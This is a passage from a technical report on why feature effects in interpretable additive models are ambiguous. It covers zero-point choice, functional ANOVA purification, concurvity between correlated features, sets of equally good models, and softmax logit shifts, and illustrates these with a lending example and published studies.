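The choice of zero point can also affect accuracy if someone then simplifies the model. Posfai and colleagues deleted the pair terms after fixing each of the four gauges and got four different additive models. Each one approximated the full model best on sequences from the distribution that defined its gauge.

### Is one zero point natural?

Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024), in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, argue for using the average over all possible sequences as the zero point. This average is the single guess at a sequence's activity with the smallest total squared error, and adding the average effect of each letter gives the best possible additive prediction. A reference sequence does worse on this test and makes the description depend on which sequence one picks. In a small example, they show that the effects of single mutations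 can explain none of the variation or most of it, depending on the reference. They also object that nothing accounts for the reference sequence's own activity under this convention, since all its letters contribute zero. In the lending example, the same oddity would arise for an applicant with low income and low debt, whose chart is blank in the original coding.

Bitbol, Dwyer and colleagues (2016) give a more practical argument for the zero-sum gauge in *Inferring interaction partners from protein sequences*. They wanted to use the joint terms for pairs of positions to find proteins that bind to each other, so they chose the gauge that makes those terms as small as possible and leaves everything else to single positions. That is a good reason for their task, but it doesn't necessarily apply to others. Park and colleagues themselves accept that a single reference sequence is useful to someone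 interested in mutations in that sequence.

Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024), in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, reply that the two descriptions contain the same information. They consider two positions where only the double mutant is active, with activity 1. Measured from averages, the constant, both single-position terms and the joint term are each 1/4. With the unmutated sequence as the reference, the joint term is 1 and the rest are zero. Each mutation seems to matter by itself only in the first description, but they call the difference "merely a matter of how the coefficients are interpreted".

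Part of this dispute concerns estimation. Park and colleagues found that measuring from a single reference greatly amplifies experimental noise. Dupic and colleagues attribute this to calculating the coefficients by subtracting individual measurements. They show that least-squares fits in the two conventions give identical predictions, and that a linear formula converts one set of coefficients into the other. In their reply, *Response to “Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple”*, Park and colleagues maintain that this equivalence does not account for how differently the two approaches analyze cause and effect.

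Their example of the active double mutant supports a narrower version of that complaint. If we fit only single-position terms to it by least squares, each mutation gets an effect of 0.5, although neither mutation alone has any effect on the reference sequence. The 0.5 is an average over backgrounds, whichever zero point we use to display it. Dupic and colleagues are right that the predictions agree, but the coefficient no longer describes what happens to the reference, as Park and colleagues argue. Neither point is a reason to prefer a particular zero point when the model really is additive, meaning that a mutation has the same effect on every background.

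The lender also has a weaker case for a natural zero than the biologist does. DNA has a fixed set of four letters, so weighting them equally is at least a well-defined choice, whereas the lender chooses how to divide income into bands. With three bands weighted equally, middle income contributes about −0.33. If the lender splits the high band into two bands that both earn 3 points, the equal-weight average rises from 4/3 to 1.75 and middle income contributes −0.75, although no applicant's score has changed. Weighting the bands by actual applicants avoids this problem, but the lender must then specify which applicants to use.

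A shared convention is still useful when its zero has no special meaning. Angioletti, Nobile and colleagues (2026), in *PHASE*, fitted separate models to simulations of a cell receptor in its inactive and active states. They put both models in the zero-sum gauge, then subtracted one model's score from the other's. The difference orders the receptor's shapes from inactive to active, but they warn that zero does not mark the point where both states are equally likely. The lender must be similarly careful if it refits its model every year and centres it on that year's applicants. An income contribution that falls from +0.1 to −1.1 may reflect a change in the model or only a change in who applied, and comparing the two years' contrasts will show which.

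## What happens when features interact?

Centring is enough when every effect depends on a single feature. In a model that also has joint effects, which are functions of two or more features, whole functions can move from one term to another, not only constants. Consider the score

F(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂

Park, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model*, give a second way of writing it:

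F(x₁, x₂) = −x₁ + x₂ + x₁(x₂ + 2)

The second version takes 2x₁ away from the effect of x₁ and adds it to the joint effect. Every prediction stays the same, but the effect of x₁ now slopes down instead of up. The exchange works with any function h of x₁:

[f₁(x₁) + h(x₁)] + [f₁₂(x₁, x₂) − h(x₁)] = f₁(x₁) + f₁₂(x₁, x₂)

A contrast read from a single curve is therefore no longer invariant. Raising x₁ by 1 adds 1 to its effect in the first version and subtracts 1 in the second. Only the change in the whole score, 1 + x₂, is the same in both. The first curve matches that change when x₂ = 0, and the second when x₂ = −2.

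A single curve also no longer shows whether the model uses a feature. A model can have a flat effect for x₁ and still rely on x₁ heavily through a joint effect. Conversely, a model can have a sloping effect equal to x₁ and not use x₁ at all, if a joint effect of −x₁ cancels it.

### Why overall centring is not enough

Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, describe a whole family of such versions. For any two numbers α and β, the score above equals

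−αβ + (1 + β)x₁ + (1 + α)x₂ + (x₁ − α)(x₂ − β)

Setting α = β = 0 gives the first version, and setting α = 0 and β = −2 gives the second. With α = β = −1, both single-feature effects disappear and the model is written as −1 + (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1). If the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the joint effect accounts for a third of the score's variance in the first version and all of it in the third.

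Requiring each term to average zero overall does not determine the effects uniquely. If both features average zero, the effects (1 + β)x₁ and (1 + α)x₂ also average zero for any α and β. If the features are also independent, the joint effect averages αβ, which is zero whenever α or β is zero. With α = 0, β can take any value, and the slope of x₁ changes with it. If the features have a correlation of ρ, the requirement becomes αβ = −ρ, which still leaves one of the two numbers free.

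We can see the leftover freedom by holding one feature fixed. In the second version, the joint effect is x₁(x₂ + 2). Its overall average is zero, but its average over x₂ is 2 when x₁ is held at 1 and 6 when x₁ is held at 3. In general, this average is 2x₁, which depends only on x₁ and could just as well be part of the effect of x₁.

The stronger sum-to-zero constraint rules this out by requiring a joint effect to average zero over each of its features at every fixed value of the others. For two features, f₁₂(x₁, x₂) must average zero over x₁ at each fixed value of x₂, and over x₂ at each fixed value of x₁. Single-feature effects need only the ordinary constraint.

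Only one decomposition can meet these conditions. Suppose that two decompositions of the same function of two features both do, and subtract one from the other term by term:

d₀ + d₁(x₁) + d₂(x₂) + d₁₂(x₁, x₂) = 0

Averaging over both features removes everything except d₀, so d₀ = 0. Averaging over x₂ alone removes d₂ and d₁₂, so d₁(x₁) = 0 for every x₁. Likewise, averaging over x₁ alone gives d₂ = 0, and then d₁₂ must be zero too. *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA model* (2025) states the general theorem, which holds for any number of features, except possibly at inputs that the chosen distribution never produces.

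This decomposition is called the functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) and dates back to Wassily Hoeffding's work in 1948. A joint effect that meets the slice condition is called a purified interaction. Lengerich and colleagues define it as the variation in the outcome that no smaller set of features can represent. When the features are independent, the terms are uncorrelated, so the variance of the score is the sum of the terms' variances.

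Park, Kim and Kim (2026), in *SCAN*, work out the decomposition of x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ for features spread evenly between 0 and 1:

5/4 + (3/2)(x₁ − 1/2) + (3/2)(x₂ − 1/2) + (x₁ − 1/2)(x₂ − 1/2)

Purifying the version with −x₁ gives the same four terms. The slope of 3/2 is the average of 1 + x₂ over the population. For a population in which x₂ averaged −2, the slope would be −1, and purification would give the falling curve.

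### AND and OR

Two logical operations show how misleading an unpurified joint effect can be. Let x₁ and x₂ each be 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally likely. AND equals 1 only when both inputs are 1, like the activity of the double mutant in the protein dispute, and OR equals 1 when at least one is. They look like different kinds of interaction, but each can be written in terms of the other:

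x₁ AND x₂ = x₁ + x₂ − (x₁ OR x₂)

A chart of the AND function could therefore show either an AND table with no single-feature effects, or two strong single-feature effects with a negative OR table. Purification gives each function only one decomposition.

| Term | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Effect of x₁: at 0, at 1 | −0.25, +0.25 | −0.25, +0.25 |
| Effect of x₂: at 0, at 1 | −0.25, +0.25 | −0.25, +0.25 |
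| Purified interaction, inputs equal | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Purified interaction, inputs different | −0.25 | +0.25 |

The single-feature effects match exactly. Lengerich and colleagues call the two interactions identical, but their own formulas give them opposite signs. The sign has a plain meaning. Under AND, a second 1 adds more than the first did, and under OR it adds less. This comparison doesn't depend on the decomposition, because

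F(1, 1) − F(1, 0) − F(0, 1) + F(0, 0)

is 1 for AND and −1 for OR however we divide the function into terms.

Whether features interact depends on the scale of the outcome. Lengerich and colleagues point out that, for positive features, the product x₁x₂ contains an interaction but its logarithm, log x₁ + log x₂, does not.

### Moving mass out of a table

Many models built from decision trees store each joint effect as a table, and Lengerich and colleagues' algorithm purifies such a table by repeatedly removing the averages of its slices. They call the procedure mass-moving. For a table of two features, it works as follows:

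1. Calculate the average of each row, subtract it from the row, and add it to the effect of the feature that labels the rows.
2. Do the same with the columns and the other feature.
3. Repeat both steps until every row and column averages zero.
4. Centre the single-feature effects and add their averages to the intercept.

Suppose the lender now classifies applicants only by low or high income and low or high debt, and awards 4 points for high income with low debt and 0 otherwise. The four groups have equal weight, and at first the whole score is in the joint table.

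| Stage | Low income, high debt | Low income, low debt | High income, high debt | High income, low debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| After subtracting the income averages (0 and 2) | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| After subtracting the debt averages (−1 and 1) | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The income effect is now 0 for low income and 2 for high income, and the debt effect is −1 for high debt and 1 for low debt. Both income slices still average zero after the second step, so the table is finished. Centring the income effect changes it to −1 and 1 and adds 1 to the intercept. An applicant with high income and low debt still scores 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, and one with high income and high debt still scores 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0.

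As with the double mutant, each purified effect is an average over the population. The income effect rises by 2 from low to high income, but the same change would give someone with low debt 4 more points and someone with high debt none.

The same process works for larger joint effects, starting with the largest. The algorithm moves averages from three-feature tables into two-feature tables, then from those into single-feature effects, and finally into the intercept. This only moves amounts between terms, so the predictions don't change. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (Yang, Sudjianto and colleagues, 2024) used this algorithm to turn ordinary boosted trees into readable additive models, but stopped at three features per effect because the tables for four or more are often too large to process.

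### The choice of weights

The lender's four groups can have different weights. The weighted functional ANOVA gives each combination of feature values a weight and requires every slice to have a weighted average of zero. Suppose 80 per cent of applicants have high income, half have low debt, and income and debt are independent.

| Term | Equal weights | 80 per cent with high income |
|---|---|---|
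| Intercept | 1 | 1.6 |
| Income effect: low, high | −1, +1 | −1.6, +0.4 |
| Debt effect: high, low | −1, +1 | −1.6, +1.6 |
| Joint effect for high income and low debt | +1 | +0.4 |

In a purely additive model, a new population moves each curve up or down but doesn't change its shape. Here the difference between high and low debt grows from 2 to 3.2, because debt affects the output only for people with high income and there are now more of them. The distribution therefore affects the differences between points on a curve as well as the curve's level. An overseer who compares two purified curves needs to know that they were computed with the same weights.

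If income and debt are correlated, subtracting the column averages makes the row averages nonzero again, so the algorithm has to repeat the process. In a 2-by-2 table, each further round multiplies the remaining imbalance by the square of the correlation. With a correlation of 0.6, 36 per cent of the imbalance remains after one further round and 13 per cent after two. In tests on random tables, Lengerich and colleagues found that almost all of the movement happened in the first round.

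They tried uniform weights, weights equal to the frequencies in the training data, and a mixture of the two. They think the true distribution of the data is the correct choice, although it is seldom known. A lender that wants to compare applicants with people who only just passed would have to use that group's weights.

### Risk scores, house prices and intensive care

Lengerich and colleagues tested how much purification changes how models trained on real data are interpreted. They compared two kinds of model that include pairwise interactions. The first, a standard boosted-tree model whose trees make at most two successive splits, gives no preference to single-feature effects. The second, GA2M, is the model behind the Explainable Boosting Machine and fits single-feature effects first, then adds pairs.

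COMPAS is a commercial system that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and courts have used it in bail decisions. The researchers trained some models to imitate its scores on records from Broward County, Florida, and others to predict actual reoffending. Many single-feature effects in boosted trees without feature pairs had the opposite sign to those in the other additive models. Purified boosted trees with feature pairs matched the other models much more closely. These models were trained separately, so the comparison doesn't show that purification alone reversed the signs.

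The choice of weights also changed the size of the COMPAS effects considerably. Lengerich and colleagues write in one place that it occasionally changed the signs of the effects, but in another that it changed only their strength.

The California housing data set contains district house prices from the 1990 census. Before purification, the model's table for the joint effect of latitude and longitude had its highest values in the Pacific Ocean. No district lies there, so these were not meaningful predictions of expensive houses at sea. They came from the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco, and purification moved that influence into the separate effects of latitude and longitude.

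The models predicted whether intensive-care patients in the MIMIC-III dataset would die during their hospital stay. Purification barely changed the effect of age in GA2M but changed it noticeably in the boosted trees. It also changed the effect of blood urea nitrogen, a measure related to kidney function, even in GA2M, because that feature appeared in many pairs. Near a value of 50, the shape of the purified curve depended on the weights, so a doctor could draw different conclusions from the same model.

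Some purified curves were more jagged than the originals. Purification doesn't change the model, so the roughness must already have been in the joint effects, where someone reading only the single-feature curves would have missed it. Lengerich and colleagues suspect that tree models estimate interactions too noisily and that stronger smoothing would improve them.

Purification also changed the interpretation of an earlier experiment. Wright, Ziegler and König had tested whether random forests, which average many decision trees, could find interactions in simulated genetic data, and the results looked discouraging. Lengerich and colleagues purified the formulas behind the simulations and found that the "interaction only" and "synergistic" formulas had equally strong interactions, but the single-feature effects were three times as strong in the synergistic formula. The forests had found interactions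 more readily when the features also had strong effects of their own.

### Later methods

The mass-moving paper dates from 2019 and 2020, and later work has mostly tried to remove the limitations of its method. In *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm*, Bénard (2025) objects that the method needs the distribution of the features, which is hard to estimate when there are many features. His TreeHFD algorithm works from a sample of data instead. It finds the terms of each tree's decomposition by least squares, penalising both errors in reproducing the tree and slices whose average is not zero.

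On the California housing data, TreeHFD assigned 4 per cent of the variance in the model's output to the joint effect of latitude and longitude. TreeSHAP, a popular method for explaining tree models, assigned it 16 per cent, because its joint effect still contained part of the single-feature effects. TreeHFD's longitude curve also showed the peak in prices around San Francisco, which was largely absent from TreeSHAP's curve. *Explaining Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Causal Forests and the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2026) applied the method to estimates of how treatment effects vary between people, and *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) applied it to image classifiers.

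Models made from smooth curves can meet the slice condition from the start. Their joint effects usually come from multiplying basis functions of one feature, x₁, by those of another, x₂. If the functions of x₂ can combine into a constant, the products can combine into functions of x₁ alone. *Tensor-product interactions in Markov-switching models* (2025) explains how to prevent this by removing the constant from each feature's basis before multiplying.

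Neural networks are harder to constrain. In *Neural Decomposition*, Märtens and Yau (2020) added penalties to the training objective that grow as a slice's average moves away from zero. In their test, a fixed penalty did not satisfy the constraints. Combining two penalties, one of which adjusted during training, brought the averages close to zero but not exactly to it.

### A network that cannot break the constraint

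Park, Kong and colleagues avoid penalties by using basis functions that always average zero. Their model is called ANOVA-TPNN, where TPNN stands for tensor product neural network. Each basis function is a smooth step:

φ(x) = [1 − σ((x − b)/γ)] + c·σ((x − b)/γ)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1, b is the position of the step, and γ determines how gradual it is. The function is close to 1 well below b and close to c well above it. If η is the average of the sigmoid term over the feature's distribution, the model sets

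c = −(1 − η)/η

The average of φ is then (1 − η) + cη = 0. For a sharp step with a quarter of the cases above it, η is 0.25 and c is −3, so φ is 1 for three quarters of the cases and −3 for the rest. Training can move the step or change its width, and c adjusts to keep the average at zero.

An effect is a weighted sum of these steps, and a joint effect is a weighted sum of products such as φ₁(x₁)φ₂(x₂). When x₂ is fixed, the second factor is constant and the first averages zero over x₁, so every slice averages zero. The constraint reduces the model's flexibility only slightly. The researchers prove that, with enough basis functions, the model can approximate any reasonably smooth function that satisfies the slice condition. In their tests, it predicted about as well as competing models.

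They then measured how much the effects changed when they trained the model on ten random samples of the same data. For each effect and each input x, the stability score is

Σⱼ (fʲ(x) − f̄(x))² / Σⱼ fʲ(x)²

where fʲ is the estimate from sample j and f̄ is the average of the ten. Averaging over inputs and effects gives the overall score, and 0 means that all ten estimates agree. On California housing with pairs, ANOVA-TPNN scored 0.035, compared with 0.071 for neural additive models and 0.075 for neural basis models, which build all their effects from a shared set of small networks. It was also the most stable with pairs on the other eight data sets.

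A second experiment used data simulated from three known formulas. The researchers ranked all possible effects by their average absolute size and checked whether the real ones came first. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance, ANOVA-TPNN scored 1.000, 0.943 and 0.956. Neural basis models scored between 0.477 and 0.522. Neural additive models scored between 0.311 and 0.381, which is below chance and means that absent effects tended to rank above real ones.

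Both tests favour a model that is already centred. Adding the same large constant to all ten estimates would lower the stability score without bringing the curves closer together. Adding a constant that varied between samples would raise it. Average absolute size also depends on the zero point, and a joint effect that doesn't exist can look large if the model's joint term has absorbed single-feature effects. The main comparisons appear to have used the competitors' effects as trained, since Park, Kong and colleagues describe purifying them only in an appendix check of two effects in one data set.

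| Stability on California housing | ANOVA-TPNN | Neural additive model | Neural basis model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All effects, competitors as trained | 0.035 | 0.071 | 0.075 |
| Latitude, competitors purified | 0.006 | 0.067 | 0.104 |
| Longitude, competitors purified | 0.015 | 0.094 | 0.103 |

The competitors remained much less stable after purification. Park, Kong and colleagues conclude that the instability comes partly from the networks themselves, not only from the missing constraint. The ten trained networks are different functions, so part of the problem is what this report calls estimation ambiguity.

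They also trained their own network without the constraint, which made its stability score 1.3 to 2.6 times as high on two data sets. This is better evidence that the constraint matters, but part of the increase may come from shifts that purification would have removed. The experiment on finding real effects has no purified comparison.

Later results are more mixed. Park, Kim and Kim, from the same research group, tested several models on three simulated formulas and scored pair effects separately from single-feature effects. For pairs, ANOVA-TPNN, which has the constraint built in, scored 0.893, 0.946 and 0.558, while neural basis models scored 0.739, 0.950 and 0.726. ANOVA-TPNN had a clear advantage on only one of the three formulas. Their new model, SCAN, returns to purifying after training because it learns which features to combine, so there is no fixed list of joint effects to constrain.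 They list a version that meets the constraint throughout training as future work.

Effects that are stable across training runs can still be unhelpful. Ten runs may agree on a curve because they share the same bias, and their agreement doesn't show whether the chosen weights suit the overseer's question. The constraint also doesn't prevent equally accurate models from disagreeing. Park, Kong and colleagues used ANOVA-TPNN without pairs to predict whether a photograph was labelled male or female from attributes such as "wearing lipstick". In one version, lipstick made "male" more likely. In another, they required lipstick to make "male" less likely and set similar requirements for other attributes, and accuracy changed only from 98.5 to 98.4 per cent. Both versions satisfied sum-to-zero, and because neither contained joint effects, changing the zero point could not have reversed the direction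 of the lipstick effect.

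## What happens when features are correlated?

Feature effects can differ most between equally accurate models when the features carry the same information. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are two copies of the same measurement, which takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, and the best prediction is twice the measurement. The table gives three of the many ways to divide that prediction between the effects of x₁ and x₂.

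| Value of x₁ and x₂ | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | −4 | −2 | 2 | 4 |
| One-sided version: f₁ | −4 | −2 | 2 | 4 |
| One-sided version: f₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Even version: f₁ and f₂ alike | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Zigzag version: f₁ | −1 | −3 | 3 | 1 |
| Zigzag version: f₂ | −3 | 1 | −1 | 3 |

Every effect already averages zero, so we cannot use centring to choose between the versions. We cannot use the data either. The versions predict 4, 0 and −2 for x₁ = 2 and x₂ = −2, but that combination never occurs.

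### Concurvity

Features don't have to be identical for this to happen. Concurvity is the situation in which some function of one feature can be approximated by functions of the others:

hᵢ(xᵢ) ≈ Σⱼ≠ᵢ hⱼ(xⱼ)

As Zhang and colleagues show, we can then add any multiple Δ of hᵢ to the effect of feature i and nearly cancel it through the other effects:

[fᵢ(xᵢ) + Δhᵢ(xᵢ)] + Σⱼ≠ᵢ [fⱼ(xⱼ) − Δhⱼ(xⱼ)] ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ)

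If the functions h average zero, the new effects are centred whenever the old ones were, so centring does not prevent the exchange.

A table of feature correlations may not reveal the problem. In *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023) drew x₁ from a bell curve centered at zero and set x₂ = |x₁|. The two features are uncorrelated, yet a function of x₁ alone can reproduce x₂ perfectly. When they trained a neural additive model to predict x₂, it used both features, and the two effects had a correlation of 0.92.

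Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, derive a limit on the damage for a model with two centred effects. Let ρ be the highest correlation that any function of the first input can have with any function of the second. Then, leaving out noise that no model could predict,

average squared error of an effect ≤ average squared error of the prediction / (1 − ρ²)

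When the correlation ρ is 0.9, an effect's squared error can be about 5 times that of the prediction, and when ρ is 0.99, about 50 times. When ρ is 1, this ratio has no limit, and a model can predict perfectly even when its effects are badly wrong.

More data doesn't remove concurvity if one input determines the other throughout the population, as when a photograph of a skin lesion shows a doctor's pen mark that is also recorded as a separate feature. But concurvity can also arise by chance in a small sample. A flexible network can fit almost any pattern across a few hundred training points, so the effect fitted to one feature can closely match the effect fitted to another even when the features are independent. Pfeuffer and colleagues note that a larger sample may remove this chance concurvity, though more flexible networks need more data.

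### Two models of one simulation

Zhang and colleagues tested the problem on simulated data designed by Kovács (2022), where the true formula is known. X₁, X₂ and X₃ are random numbers between 0 and 1. The other four features follow from them, each with a little noise:

X₄ = X₂³ + X₃², X₅ = X₃², X₆ = X₂² + X₄², X₇ = X₁X₂

The outcome is Y = 2X₁² + X₅³ + 2 sin(X₆), plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. X₃ is not in the formula, but X₅ is nearly X₃², so a curve close to X₃⁶ can replace X₅³. The researchers trained neural additive models on three sets of features, five times each.

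| Features | Test error | Spread over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 0.5205 | 0.0096 |
| X₁, X₅, X₆ | 0.5281 | 0.0123 |
| X₁, X₃, X₆ | 0.5387 | 0.0092 |

Noise alone accounts for an error of 0.5. The correct three features perform 2 per cent better than the substitute set, which is about as much as the results vary between training runs. But the effect plots differ, because one model has a curve for X₅ and doesn't use X₃, while the other has a curve for X₃ and doesn't use X₅. If the substitute curve follows X₃⁶, raising X₃ from 0.5 to 1 adds almost 1 to the second model's prediction and nothing to the first's. Contrasts and claims that a model doesn't use a feature can therefore change when the model changes, even though they stay the same under any change of zero point.

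*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) similarly found in real data that explanations of predictive models disagreed more when features were highly correlated, probably because more models then fit about equally well.

### Penalising correlated effects

Siems and colleagues proposed a remedy that works during training. They add to the usual error a penalty equal to a constant λ times the average absolute correlation between pairs of effects:

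R = average over all pairs i, j of |Corr(fᵢ(xᵢ), fⱼ(xⱼ))|

They claimed that this removes the ambiguity caused by effects that cancel each other and makes importance scores more consistent, with little loss of accuracy. Their theoretical argument is that non-constant effects cannot add up to a constant if they are all uncorrelated with each other.

The penalty worked as intended in their experiments. In the example with x₂ = |x₁|, it brought the correlation between the effects from 0.92 to −0.03. On the California housing data, they trained 60 models with the penalty and 60 without. The effects of population and number of households, which largely cancelled each other without the penalty, became small with it. Importance scores varied less between runs, but the average test error rose by 10 per cent, from about 0.58 to 0.64. For closely related pairs such as latitude and longitude, the scores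 also fell into two clusters, because the penalty favours models that rely on one feature of the pair, and which one varied between runs.

The theoretical argument rules out cancellation among the effects of one model, but the ambiguity concerns the difference between two models, so the argument doesn't show that only one decomposition is left. In the opening table, the penalty discourages the even version, whose effects have a correlation of 1, but the effects of the zigzag version are exactly uncorrelated. The effects of the one-sided version are also uncorrelated, if we count a flat effect as uncorrelated. Exchanging f₁ and f₂ in the zigzag or one-sided version gives another solution. Siems and colleagues' plot for two identical features shows uncorrelated effects that still have a clear non-linear relationship.

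Zhang and colleagues built their counterexample around this gap between being uncorrelated and being independent. They used the function

min(x₁, x₂) − 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂

with two normally distributed features whose correlation was 0.9. As they increased λ, the fitted effects became less correlated but remained dependent in a non-linear way, so it was still hard to say what either feature contributed. They suggest a penalty on dependence of every kind.

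They also point out that the single-feature terms slope downwards while the joint term rises. This part of the example is weaker because the slopes depend on how one writes the function. Purification over independent features would move part of the minimum into the single-feature effects, which would then rise until x₁ reached about 1.3. The zigzag version illustrates the main point without any interaction.

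Removing correlation can also change what the model estimates. Pfeuffer and colleagues consider a network that predicts disease from brain scans and age. Age changes the brain, and some of those changes may themselves raise the risk of disease. An image effect that is uncorrelated with age leaves out those age-related changes, so it is not the full effect of what the scan shows, though it may be the right quantity for some questions about fairness.

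### Auditing a model and learning about the world

Concurvity mainly makes estimation ambiguous. This is a problem for a scientist who wants to know whether X₃ or X₅ appears in the formula behind the data, because the two fitted models differ on this. An auditor instead wants to know what one of those models computes. She can set X₃ to 0.5 and then to 1, holding everything else fixed, and see how the output changes. As with the lender's model, she can enter any combination of inputs, so the effects are determined up to constants, however correlated the features were in the training data.

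Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, draw the same distinction and argue that the purpose should decide the method. They compared two ways of attributing the output of a linear model. One treats each feature separately and gives feature i its centred effect, βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where βᵢ is the feature's slope and μᵢ its mean. The other also credits a feature for what it reveals about correlated features, so it can assign importance to a feature the model never uses, as it did for body mass index in a mortality model trained without it.

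They tried both on a model of loan defaults. For each applicant, they took the features in order of attribution and replaced them with their averages. Following the order given by centred effects reduced the predicted risk much faster, so it is the better guide for someone deciding what to change. In a second test, they simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes, using real gene measurements from leukaemia patients. The method that shares credit among correlated genes found more of the 40. The fitted model used some genes and left out close substitutes, and a biologist choosing genes for further experiments doesn't want to miss the ones it left out.

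Models can agree on the effects of correlated features even when the data don't settle those effects. In *The Quadrilateral Loss*, Di Cecco (2026) fitted the California housing data in five ways, including with neural networks and small decision trees, and got closely matching centred curves wherever data were plentiful. He first interprets this as evidence of a single solution. But he acknowledges that for pairs such as average rooms and average bedrooms, whose correlation is above 0.8, the data determine the sum of the effects better than either effect. The five fits may agree partly because the methods all favour smooth curves.

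### If the model only sees realistic inputs

The auditor's advantage depends on combinations such as x₁ = 2 with x₂ = −2. If the deployed model never receives such a combination, the three versions in the opening table will always behave identically in use, and "the model ignores x₂" is a claim about outputs that nobody will see. If we count only realistic inputs, one known function again has several decompositions, and they differ by whole curves. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the related objection that changing features separately means evaluating a model on impossible cases.

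This objection applies fully only when the relationship between features is exact. In the simulation, X₅ differs slightly from X₃², and an auditor can query the fitted model without noise, so realistic inputs are enough to determine the model's effects. However, the calculated effects then depend on these small differences, and a model with almost the same outputs could have very different effects.

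What counts as realistic can also change. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) studied policies, which are rules for choosing successive actions. It used formal verification to confirm that several policies behaved identically in their original environment, although their attributions differed. When the environment changed, the policies behaved differently. The attributions had reflected a real difference in how the policies would generalise, even though that difference had no practical effect in the original environment.

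So the reply holds for an auditor who wants to know what the model would do if the features stopped moving together, a reasonable question before using the model in a new region. It is weaker as an explanation of an ordinary case, where it is safer to report the features' combined contribution. When the measurement is 2, x₁ and x₂ together contribute 4 in every version, and only the division between them varies.

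### Reporting many good models

The scientist can instead report what a set of good models has in common. Statisticians call this a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. It contains every model whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the best model's. Zhang and colleagues recommend showing several of these models to experts, who can apply knowledge that isn't in the data.

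*Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives a way to do this for additive models with step-shaped effects. The method approximates the set of good models by an ellipsoid in coefficient space, then searches the ellipsoid for each feature's lowest and highest importance. In a diabetes data set, glucose was the most important feature throughout the set, so that ranking does not depend on which good model one fits.

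Other findings did not hold up. In one model of deaths in intensive care, the effect of PFratio, a measure of how well the lungs supply oxygen, dropped suddenly near a value of 330. Zhong and colleagues sampled 10,000 good models, and the drop appeared in 7,012 of them. In some of the others, the curve jumped upwards instead. Only about 0.01 per cent of the data fell in that range, so the curve could change a lot there with almost no loss of accuracy.

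Later work extends the idea beyond additive models. In *Beyond the Single-Best Model*, Cavus, van Rijn and Biecek (2025) trained up to about 20 models of various kinds on each of 35 data sets and kept those within 5 per cent of the best. They averaged the models' curves for a feature and drew a confidence band around the average. In 15 of the 29 data sets with a reported result, the band contained less than 70 per cent of the best model's curve. This somewhat overstates the disagreement, because the band is meant to show uncertainty about the average curve, not to contain each model's curve, and it tends to narrow as models are added.

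Considering many good models makes the explanation less definite. A feature's attribution becomes a range instead of a single bar, and "the main reason" may become two candidates with no order between them. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) accepts this ambiguity and looks for statements about additive models on which the good models agree. Someone must also choose how much worse than the best a model can be and still count as good, and a larger tolerance generally gives wider ranges. For neural networks, according to *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), computing the full set of good models is generally intractable, so researchers see only the ones their training procedures happen to reach. Zhong and colleagues leave open how a person could take in so many models. A refused applicant also gains little from the range, because the lender used only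 one model to refuse her.

### Why the effects are not causal

Even perfect agreement across the set would not show what an intervention would do. In the simulation, raising X₃ raises X₅ and X₄, and through them the outcome. The model with the correct three features ignores X₃ because it adds nothing to the prediction once X₅ and X₆ are known. Pfeuffer and colleagues therefore call their effects purely statistical, and say that a causal reading would need further assumptions, such as the absence of unmeasured common causes. If such a cause is missing from the data, all the good models can share the same error. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) notes that existing methods for measuring importance across good models do not protect against this.

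Di Cecco cites a well-known additive model in which asthma lowered the predicted risk of dying from pneumonia. An auditor of the model would be right to report that effect. But the pattern came from how hospitals triaged asthma patients, and a doctor who concluded from it that asthma is protective might send home the patients who most needed care.

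## What happens when a model chooses among several outcomes?

The lender's model has so far produced a single score. When a model has several outcomes, softmax creates another decomposition ambiguity, because adding the same amount c to every outcome's logit leaves the probabilities unchanged:

exp(zₖ + c) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ + c) = eᶜ exp(zₖ) / (eᶜ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)) = pₖ

Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so logits of 102, 101 and 100 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0. *AutoTool* (2025) also proves the converse, that two sets of logits give the same probabilities only if they differ by a common constant.

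The constant must be the same for every outcome, but it can differ from case to case because softmax handles one case at a time. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that we can add any function of the input to all the logits without changing the probabilities. They conclude that individual logits are "meaningless on their own".

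### A whole curve is free

In an additive model with m outcomes, the logit for outcome k has its own intercept and effects:

Fₖ(x) = βₖ + f₁ₖ(x₁) + f₂ₖ(x₂) + … + fₚₖ(xₚ)

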